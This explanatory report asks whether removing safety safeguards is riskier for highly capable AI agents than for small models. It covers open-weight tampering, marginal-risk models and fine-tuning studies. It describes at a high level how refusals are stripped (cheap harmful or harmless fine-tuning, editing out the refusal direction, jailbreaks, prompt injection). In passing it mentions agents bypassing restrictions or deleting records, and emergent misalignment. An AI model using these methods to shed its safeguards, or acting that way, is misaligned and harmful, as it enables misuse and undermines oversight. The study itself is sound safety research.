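# Whether Removing Safety Safeguards Is Riskier for Highly Capable AI Agents than for Small Models

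## What AI safeguards are and how they are removed

An AI safeguard, often called a guardrail, is anything a developer adds to an AI model, or to the service around it, to stop people from using the model for harm or to stop the model from acting harmfully itself. The most familiar safeguard is refusal, such as when a chatbot declines to help someone with a weapon. Others are hidden from users, such as a second AI system that checks each answer and blocks the dangerous ones.

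People remove AI safeguards, switch them off or find ways around them, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes by accident. The resulting harm presumably depends on what the model can do without them. A small model on a laptop may contain little dangerous knowledge, while one that can write working attack code and run it through a long series of steps unsupervised may contain a great deal. Testing this intuition requires careful definitions of "safeguard", "removal" and "capable".

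A language model is a large neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights (or parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. Small models have a few hundred million weights and large ones have hundreds of billions. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Some developers publish this file, making the model an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and change. Others offer a hosted model, which means they keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model.

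### The layers of safeguard

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, sorts safeguards by how much control a developer needs over the environment the model runs in. The list starts with safeguards on what the model knows and ends with safeguards on who may use it.

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A model trained on a lot of virology may give better help with harmful biology than one that wasn't. Filtering is hard to do well because the datasets are enormous, filters make mistakes, and whether a document is harmful often depends on who is reading it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge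 than on narrow behaviours. Unlearning, a related technique, is meant to suppress a dangerous ability that the model has already acquired, but it has so far proved fragile.

The next safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Usually, people rate the model's answers, and developers train it further to favour the kinds of answers that were rated well. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to withstand them. None of this training removes the model's knowledge, so a model that declines to explain how to make a toxin may still hold the explanation in its weights. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore measure the "safety gap", the difference in usable dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

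The remaining layers sit outside the model. Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and outputs and block harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against both accidental harm and misuse, though they require extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Monitoring includes looking for suspicious patterns in how someone uses the model, closing that person's account, and reading the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. It matters most for agents, meaning models that use tools and carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. A provider or customer can also confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which it can't post to the internet or edit files elsewhere, and require a person to approve risky steps. Access rules determine who can use the model at all.

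| Safeguard | What it does | Where it sits | Present in a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Keeps dangerous material out of training | Weights | Yes |
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Weights | Yes, until someone changes the weights |
| Safety classifiers | Check requests and outputs and block harmful ones | Provider's service | No |
| Monitoring | Lets people spot misuse or harmful conduct and step in | Provider's service | No |
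| Access rules | Limit who may use the model, and for what | Provider's service | No |

A company that builds a legitimate product on an open-weight model can add its own classifier and monitoring, but someone who wants harmful output won't add them. For these users, who matter most for misuse risk, the model has only the protections in its weights.

The line between open and hosted models is less sharp than it looks in the table. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights, training data and code are all free to use. One level in the middle lets customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. These customers can change how the model behaves without having its weights. Dombrowski and colleagues treat changes to the weights as a threat to open-weight models alone, which seems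 slightly oversimplified. Still, customers have to give their training examples to the provider, who can inspect them and keep running a classifier on the model's outputs.

### Why open weights lose their safeguards more easily

Open-weight models are useful because people can run and change them freely. Researchers can study their internals, small companies can adapt them to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to anybody. The same freedom makes their safeguards weak, because users can also undo a model's refusal training. Bengio and colleagues add that a malicious user can delete any protective code that came with the weights, and can do all of this on a private machine, where no provider sees it.

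Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which will put off casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. A developer can fix a flaw in a hosted model for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't make people switch to it. Attackers can also study an open-weight model to find weaknesses that carry over to similar hosted ones.

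Many users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove safeguards, and how much a given release adds to what people could already do (its marginal risk) is a separate question. Some safeguards in the weights are harder to remove than others. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which filtering the training data resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times as well as defences that developers added after training, though filtering may weaken some useful abilities. This makes sense because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing material instead of just getting it to reveal what it already knows.

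Open-weight models can be large. Meta's Llama 3 family, all open-weight, includes a model with 405 billion parameters, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best hosted ones on prominent benchmarks. If a hosted model's weights were stolen, the thief could likewise run it without the company's classifiers, monitoring or access rules, and would lack the reputation and legal exposure that make a company careful. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed.

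### Four ways to lose a safeguard

Someone can deliberately remove a model's safeguards by changing its weights. The usual method is to fine-tune the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests, after which it tends to comply with others. Another method requires no training. Researchers have found that a model's internal activity shifts in a characteristic direction when it is about to refuse, and that a model mostly stops refusing if its weights are edited to prevent that shift. In tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, this method reduced the quality of the model's ordinary answers less than fine-tuning did, which matters for risk because a model that no longer refuses is not much use to an attacker if its abilities are badly damaged. A related method leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal activity while it runs, but this also requires a copy of the weights.

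Safeguards can also be lost by accident. A company might fine-tune a model on its own harmless documents to make a better assistant for its customers, and weaken the model's refusals as a side effect. Dombrowski and colleagues build one of their two test scenarios around this case. They worry that the company will then publish its version or offer it as a service, and that people with worse intentions will find it. Because the loss was unintentional, nobody may think to test for it.

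Bypass by prompting, or jailbreaking, leaves the model unchanged. The user words a request so that the model does what its safeguards should prevent, for example by disguising the request or splitting a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent. This works on both hosted and open-weight models, and it is the method developers have worked hardest to prevent. One public effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, according to Bengio and colleagues, who describe a cat-and-mouse game in which developers fix weaknesses and attackers look for new ones. Agents face a variant called prompt injection, in which something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, contains hostile instructions, so the person responsible for the agent may have no part in the attack. In figures that developers published for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025,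 the success rate of prompt injection fell over time but stayed fairly high.

The provider can also switch safeguards off. Testers need this because a refusal doesn't show them what the model could have done. Some vetted users need it too. For example, a security engineer checking whether a flaw in her company's software is exploitable will ask for much the same code as an attacker would. Trusted access schemes give such users a model with fewer safeguards in a specified field. Because the provider still holds the weights, it can lift the refusals while keeping the logs, and it can quickly reverse the decision, which is impossible for anyone who has published the weights. However, the provider risks having vetted the wrong person or given a test agent more freedom than anyone intended.

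How long safeguards stay off depends on how they were removed. A jailbreak may produce one harmful answer before a classifier or a patch stops it from working. If someone removes the safeguards by altering a copy of an open-weight model, that copy stays altered for everyone who downloads it.

### Capability and autonomy

Capability is how hard a task a model can do, and autonomy is how much it can do without a person directing it. The two tend to rise together, but a highly capable model that only answers questions in a chat window poses different dangers from a mediocre model with full control of a computer.

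Researchers often use parameter count as a proxy for capability because it is easy to look up for open-weight models. It works reasonably well within one model family. The five Llama 3 models in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters but share a developer and broadly the same training approach, so they differ mainly in size. Parameter count is a poor guide when comparing models from different families and years. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from training after the initial stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from size alone. A small model from 2026 can therefore beat a much larger one from a few years earlier. Benchmark scores are a better guide where they exist, and the research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single index.

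The usual yardstick for autonomy is the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR gets the number by fitting a curve to each agent's results. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

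*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

The name "time horizon" misleads people. The figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

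In March 2025 the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour. By May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024. However, each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than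 extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

AI models do less well on work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff judged none of the results useful, although the newest models had gone from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it within a year. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of the six, which included the top two models on Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

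The time horizon is therefore an imperfect measure of autonomy. It depends a good deal on capability, and it doesn't account for which tools, passwords and permissions people give an agent, or whether anyone has to approve what it does. When an operator removes a model's sandbox, the model can do more damage, but its time horizon stays the same.

### Misuse and misaligned conduct

Removing safeguards can lead to misuse, in which a model helps someone who wants to do harm, and to misaligned conduct, in which the model does something harmful that nobody asked for. For example, an agent assigned to repair a failing program might bypass a restriction that blocks its progress or delete records it should have left alone. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction between malicious use and malfunctions. They consider malfunctions a greater risk with agents because people have less chance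 to intervene before a failure does damage.

Refusal training and safety classifiers mostly address misuse, while sandboxes and human approval mostly address the model's own conduct. A model that has lost only its refusals is dangerous because it will obey anyone, but that doesn't mean it has harmful aims of its own. A model that refuses every request for help with poisoning someone can still behave badly when it is left to run a company's servers.

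Misuse and misconduct by the model can overlap. An injected instruction turns an agent against its own user, which is misuse by an outsider but looks like the agent's own misconduct. Fine-tuning can also cause both at once. Some models that researchers fine-tuned on one narrow task then behaved harmfully across many unrelated tasks, an effect known as emergent misalignment. An experiment that counts how many weapons questions a model answers after its safeguards are removed will detect misuse but miss misconduct.

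## The reasoning for and against a link between capability and risk

A count of answered weapons questions also ignores how good the answers are. Once someone has removed their refusals, a small model and a highly capable one may both comply with every harmful request, but perhaps only the capable one gives help that works. The difference is easier to reason about as a formula:

added harm = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *S*

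*N* is the number of attempts to cause a particular harm. *p*₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the unguarded model, and *p*₀ is the chance that it succeeds with the best alternative people already have, which could be a search engine, a hired expert, another AI model, or the same model with its safeguards on. *S* is severity, the average harm from one success, measured in deaths, dollars, or another suitable unit. If *p*₁ is lower than *p*₀, people will presumably stick with the alternative, and the added harm is zero.

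As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 attackers each make one attempt with an unguarded model and have no other tool that works. With a small model that succeeds 0.1% of the time, about one attacker succeeds. With a capable model that succeeds 10% of the time, about 100 do. If the attackers already had a tool that works 9% of the time, about 90 would have succeeded without either model, so the capable model would add only about 10 successes. The small model would add none, because the attackers would keep using the better tool.

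The existing tool reduces what the capable model adds by nine tenths, but the less capable model adds nothing. So capability is still relevant when good alternatives exist, because a model has to outperform them before the loss of its safeguards matters much.

### Marginal risk

The subtraction in the formula comes from the idea of marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned into a framework for judging open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Analysts using the framework compare the risk from these models with the risk from hosted models or older technology such as web search. In six steps, they name the threat and the people behind it, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence that open models add to the risk, judge how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions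 and uncertainties. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the risk to society, but not that the six were wrong.

They also judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, many of these models ran on an iPhone or a MacBook, and there were already victims. So in early 2024, the greater of the two risks came from models that almost anyone could run.

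The cybersecurity judgement is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated vulnerability discovery with open models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a statement by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working attack code without human guidance. Although that model is hosted, its results show how much *p*₁ can change in two years.

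The safety gap limits marginal risk if attackers can use the guarded version of a model. That version is then one of their alternatives, so *p*₀ is at least as high as its success rate. Removing the safeguards can therefore raise the success rate per attempt by at most the safety gap, and raises it by less if some other tool beats the guarded model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the gap widens as models get larger. A wide gap is necessary but not sufficient for a large marginal risk.

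### The case for a link

Refusal training affects whether a model helps, and capability affects how much the help is worth. The two multiply, so the same loss of refusals does more harm in a better model. The effect is especially strong for tasks with many steps. If every step has to work, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

*p* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where each *q* is the chance of completing a step given that the earlier ones worked. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use this structure to model nine kinds of cyberattack. To see what it implies, take an invented attack with ten steps. At 50% reliability per step it succeeds about 0.1% of the time, and at 80% it succeeds about 11% of the time. The hundredfold difference between the small and capable models in the earlier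 example could therefore come from a fairly modest difference in reliability.

A single weak step can also make the whole attack likely to fail. If nine steps each succeed 95% of the time and a tenth succeeds 1% of the time, the attack succeeds about 0.6% of the time. If the weak step improves to 50%, the attack's success rate rises to about 32%. Tse and colleagues call the abilities that limit success in this way "bottleneck capabilities" and recommend that developers pay particular attention to them.

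Agents strengthen the argument because they do the steps themselves. A chat model gives its answer to a person, whose own skill then limits what happens next. An agent can supply the skill that the person lacks, so more people can make a serious attempt and *N* rises along with *p*₁. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates a similar effect for AI that coaches people, a weaker form of help. He models a case in which AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning an attack, with no further mitigations. The number of people able to engineer such a virus and avoid being stopped rises from about 89,000 to 981,000, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The chance rises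 by a smaller factor than the number of people because he assumes that most of the newcomers are less likely to try.

These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher death toll is 1,200 to 305,000, and there are few past attacks to check it against. Six subject experts and five people with excellent forecasting records reviewed the model, and their median estimate was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. This is decent support for the direction and rough size of the effect, though the reviewers worked within a structure Righetti had chosen.

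Software agents are also easy to copy. An attacker who wants a hundred human accomplices has to find, pay and trust them, whereas an attacker with a capable agent can start a hundred copies. If each try has a 10% chance of success and the tries are independent, at least one of 20 succeeds 88% of the time. At 0.1% per try, the figure is 2%. Real attempts aren't independent, however, and GPT-5's uneven results on METR's tasks suggest that copies of a model will often fail at the same point. In the cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change. More attempts give the police more chances to detect the attacker, and attackers need infrastructure to run them.

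Murray and colleagues find that estimated risk rises with ability. They asked nine cybersecurity experts how the risk of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies would change if attackers had AI that could solve progressively harder test problems, and the experts' estimates of total losses rose throughout. For the full set of nine attack types, the team used a language model to play several experts. With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses were above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine, and they were significantly higher again with AI that could solve every problem in the tests. This is weak evidence, since people who expect a link will put one into their estimates, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. But it does show that specialists still predict more risk from more capable AI when they have to consider an attack piece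 by piece.

### The case against a link

The marginal risk of a capable model may still be small, because the other models available to attackers improve too. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's best hosted models on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). An attacker would therefore have gained little by stripping the safeguards from gpt-oss-120b rather than from a rival model. Stripped models are also easy to find. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of model versions on Hugging Face deliberately modified to remove every safeguard.

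Capable models also help defenders. A model that finds flaws for an attacker can find them for the company that wrote the software, which can then fix them. This offence-defence argument depends heavily on speed. Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders have better access to their own systems and can search them first. But defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that still works. Thinking Machines Lab concedes that the same abilities could speed up attacks across many unpatched systems. Bengio and colleagues consider the balance between attack and defence uncertain, with little evidence on how AI's effects on the two interact.

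Even if defenders benefit more than attackers, that is a stronger reason to give defenders capable models, for example through trusted access, than to remove the safeguards for everyone. The offence-defence argument is strongest for defenders who need to run a model on their own machines or whom no provider will vet.

The risk also depends on how many people try to misuse a model. Small models run unmonitored on ordinary computers, and far more people can use them. In the invented example, a small model at 0.1% does as much harm as a capable one at 10% if it attracts a hundred times as many attempts and there is no better alternative. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. They also note that this protection is incomplete, because a professional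 team can remove a large model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Those users still need hardware that can run the model, but they can rent it.

Some harms also require very little ability. Fake sexual images are the clearest case, and deceptive emails may be another. Of the nine attack types that Murray and colleagues modelled, phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase in risk from the AI of late 2025, because existing models could already write personalised emails and collect information about targets. Once a model does this well enough to fool people, a better one may add little. For espionage by the most skilled attackers and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell below the baseline. According to the simulated experts, AI might mislead such attackers or slow them down, and small decreases in several factors multiplied into a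 large overall decrease. Part of the fall seems to be an artefact, because the language model gave narrower ranges than the baseline estimates had, which lowered the averages.

Most of these objections concern misuse. They apply less well to an agent's own misconduct, where there is no attacker who would otherwise have used another tool. Here *N* is the number of times people run the agent, and *p*₁ is the chance that a run goes badly wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the cyberattack study, makes the related point that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI have no baseline. If two unsafe models each have a 1% chance of causing such an event, running both roughly doubles the risk, so the first model's risk does not justify adding the second's. Whether *p*₁ rises with capability for misconduct is a separate question. A better agent might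 make fewer mistakes but do more damage with each one.

### The moving baseline

The 9% tool in the example might itself be last year's AI model. If so, the capable model adds 10 successes compared with last year and 100 compared with a world that had neither model. Both figures are correct, but reporting only the first makes the release look much safer. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which comparison they use.

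The larger problem is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule permits any release that raises attackers' success rate by no more than one percentage point. After ten releases the rate could be ten points higher, even if every developer obeyed the rule. A relative limit is worse because the increases compound. If each release may raise total risk by 10%, risk could reach 2.6 times its original level after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this exponential growth and rejects comparing each open-weight release with the one before. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

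Competition makes the baseline for comparing risk harder to trust. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of thirteen published company safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly compare risk with that from competitors' models. The argument is that a company does little harm by weakening its safeguards if an equally capable model with weaker ones is already available. For misuse, this requires that attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the last is unlikely to hold. They also worry that the least careful company would set the standard for everyone.

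A discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. Removing one developer would lower it to 96%, so each could describe its marginal contribution as about three percentage points. The arithmetic is right, but it would be absurd to conclude that each developer is nearly harmless.

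The objection shows that marginal risk shouldn't be the only test for a release, but I think it is still a useful measurement. The absolute risk of a rare catastrophe is very hard to estimate, and without some comparison people would blame AI for harms that a search engine makes just as easy. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) sensibly suggests setting a tolerable level of total risk first and comparing marginal increases against it. It adds that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their framework as a complete rule for release decisions, partly because it has no way of weighing risks against benefits.

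### Four possible relationships

Depending on how the terms of the formula change as models improve, added harm could follow any of four patterns.

| Pattern | What would produce it | What researchers would see |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | Success rates rise smoothly and stay ahead of the alternatives | Each gain in capability adds a similar amount of harm |
| Threshold | One difficult step blocks success, or the model is worse than existing tools until it overtakes them | Little added harm up to some level, then a sharp rise |
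| Levelling off | The model is already good enough, or the remaining obstacles lie outside it | Early gains in capability matter and later ones don't |
| No relation | Alternatives improve at the same rate, or wider use of small models offsets their lower success rate | Added harm is similar for weak and strong models |

The patterns can coexist because they apply to different harms. The risk from fake images may already have stopped rising with capability, while the risk from attacks on large infrastructure seems more likely to jump once AI passes a certain capability threshold. In the study by Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts thought that late-2025 AI could not meaningfully help with the sophisticated code these attacks need, but that AI able to solve all the test problems probably could.

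Researchers need results from unguarded models at several levels of capability, since two points can't distinguish steady growth from a threshold. They also need to measure both single steps and whole tasks. In the invented ten-step attack, reliability per step can climb smoothly from 50% to 80% while success on the whole attack rises from almost zero to about 11%. A researcher would report steady growth after testing only single steps, but might report a threshold after testing only the whole attack.

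It is harder to establish that risk levels off as capability rises, or that the two are unrelated, because both claims depend on what attackers could do without an unguarded model. The most direct test would give similar groups of people the same task, providing some groups with unguarded models of different capability and another with only existing tools. For dangerous tasks, researchers have to use harmless substitutes or simulated targets. These can give reasonable estimates of *p*₁ and *p*₀, but they provide almost no information about *N*, the number of people who would actually try.

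## Experiments on how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards

The formula for added harm assumes that the attacker already has an unguarded model. If safeguards were much harder to remove from large models than from small ones, fewer attackers would obtain unguarded versions of the most dangerous models, and this would offset some of the extra risk. Researchers have tested this mainly by fine-tuning open-weight models of different sizes and comparing how they answer harmful requests before and after. Larger models have so far lost their refusals about as easily as smaller ones, and in some experiments they learned harmful behaviour slightly faster.

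### Early experiments

In 2023 OpenAI began to let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of its hosted models. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned it and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2, then gave both models 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of answers graded 5 from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%, and fifty raised it to about 80%. The models also complied with kinds of harmful request that the examples did not cover. Because a few examples could weaken safety training that had used thousands or even millions, Qi and colleagues concluded that this training changes a model only superficially.

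The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary, harmless instructions. The share of answers that received the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more of its safeguards, but the two models had different developers and different safety training, so this is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) made a cleaner comparison by fine-tuning versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small number of added ones. It took one graphics processor and less than $200. All three models lost nearly all their refusals. The largest, which had been the most capable open-weight model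 at its release, refused 744 of 783 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 5 afterwards. Its score on a test of general knowledge went from 62% to 63%, which suggests that fine-tuning did not reduce its abilities.

A tenfold increase in size therefore gave no visible protection. But the attack worked so well at every size that a moderate difference in resistance could have gone undetected. Detecting one would require weaker attacks that leave some refusals in place.

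### TamperBench

Later studies used different attacks and measures of harm, which made their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of the same Llama 3 model, each hardened against tampering by other researchers.

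Two of the nine kinds of tampering were fine-tuning on harmless data, to imitate an accident. Six were fine-tuning on harmful data, including three forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak. The last changed the model's internal activity while it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 different settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model's score on a general test fell by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the most harmful setting for one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model cut its general score from 59% to 18%, which would make the model of little use to an attacker.

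The researchers scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, but plain harmful fine-tuning was nearly as damaging, averaging 0.82 against 0.84. Harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness scores, with little loss of ability.

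A model's score before tampering made little difference to its score after the worst attack. Mistral-7B-Instruct went from 0.64 to 0.90, only slightly higher than the final scores of models that began with much stronger refusals.

Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests on two larger models, trying 30 settings for each attack. These are the harmfulness scores:

| Attack | Family | 8 billion parameters | Larger model |
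|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Llama 3 | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |
| Jailbreak-tuning | Qwen3 | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |

The larger models were clearly no more resistant. Two of their three scores were higher, but this may not mean they were more vulnerable. Larger models tend to write more specific and convincing answers, which would raise their scores even if they refused just as often. Separating willingness from ability requires a direct test of dangerous knowledge, such as the one in the Safety Gap Toolkit by Dombrowski and colleagues.

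Three comparisons in two families is also a small sample. None of the 21 models had more than 8 billion parameters, and the largest Llama 3 model is about fifty times that size. The full set of attacks has therefore covered only fairly small models, although a University of Waterloo press release, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, describes the 21 as leading models.

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect on resistance to tampering. In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models were generally less harmful after tampering than raw ones. The 4-billion-parameter assistant had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the raw model, because it refused more often and its harmful answers were lower in quality. In the Llama 3 family, the assistants were more harmful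 than the raw models, especially at 1 billion parameters. Both refused at similar rates after tampering, but the assistants gave higher-quality answers.

Larger models may well be safer before anyone tampers with them. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models with their safeguards in place. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave unsafe answers to 47.1% of harmful requests, compared with 18.3% for the 8-billion-parameter model. This advantage seems to disappear after fine-tuning, since the 8-billion-parameter model in TamperBench was about as easy to tamper with as the other models.

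Latif and colleagues also found that a model can become more capable without becoming safer. When they let the same four models reason before answering, the unsafe rate rose at every size, although the increase for the largest model was small enough to be due to chance.

### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning a model on arithmetic or letter-writing can make it more willing to help with crimes. This is surprising because refusals appear to depend on a small number of directions in the space of possible weight changes. A model has billions of weights, so fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose should almost never change them along those directions.

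Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, work out what this intuition would imply. If fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, then

expected loss of safety ≈ *η*² × *T* / (2*n*)

where *η* is the size of the move, *T* is the total sensitivity of the model's safe behaviour to changes in its weights, and *n* is the number of weights. For a given *T* and *η*, a model with ten times as many weights would lose a tenth as much. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect larger models to hold on to their safeguards better.

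But real fine-tuning isn't random. Springer and colleagues argue that it can start out moving almost at right angles to the sensitive directions and still end up in them, because the new task's training objective is curved and bends the path. They prove that if the bending has strength *γ*, then early in training

movement in the sensitive directions ≥ about (*γ*/2) × *t*²

where *t* is training time and the movement is weighted by how sensitive each direction is. The loss of safety is at least about half the square of this movement, which gives

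loss of safety ≥ about *γ*² × *t*⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time would multiply this minimum loss by 16. A developer might therefore see almost no damage for a while and then a sudden failure. The theory also implies that blocking harmful directions at the start of training isn't enough, since the path can bend back towards them later.

The experiments tested only parts of this theory, and did not test the fourth-power growth. In models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, as predicted. Springer and colleagues measured how far each fine-tuned model had moved in those directions. With ordinary fine-tuning, this measure mostly separated datasets that damaged safety from those that did less harm, including some bad-advice datasets of the kind used to study emergent misalignment, but it missed one damaging dataset. With LoRA, the measure had no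 clear relationship to safety damage. The theory gives no value for *γ* at different model sizes, so it removes a reason to expect large models to be safer without showing that they are more fragile.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of the same fragility that is easier to test. They propose that a model learns to recognise harmful content during its initial training, that refusal training then connects this recognition to a refusal, and that harmless fine-tuning breaks the connection but leaves the recognition in place. If they are right, the damage should be concentrated near the model's output and easy to repair.

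One experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen. General ability suffered less, though Llama's score on a broad knowledge test still fell from 69% to 55%. Copying the final layer's activity from the original Llama model into the fine-tuned one as it began its answer restored 97% of the original model's preference for refusing.

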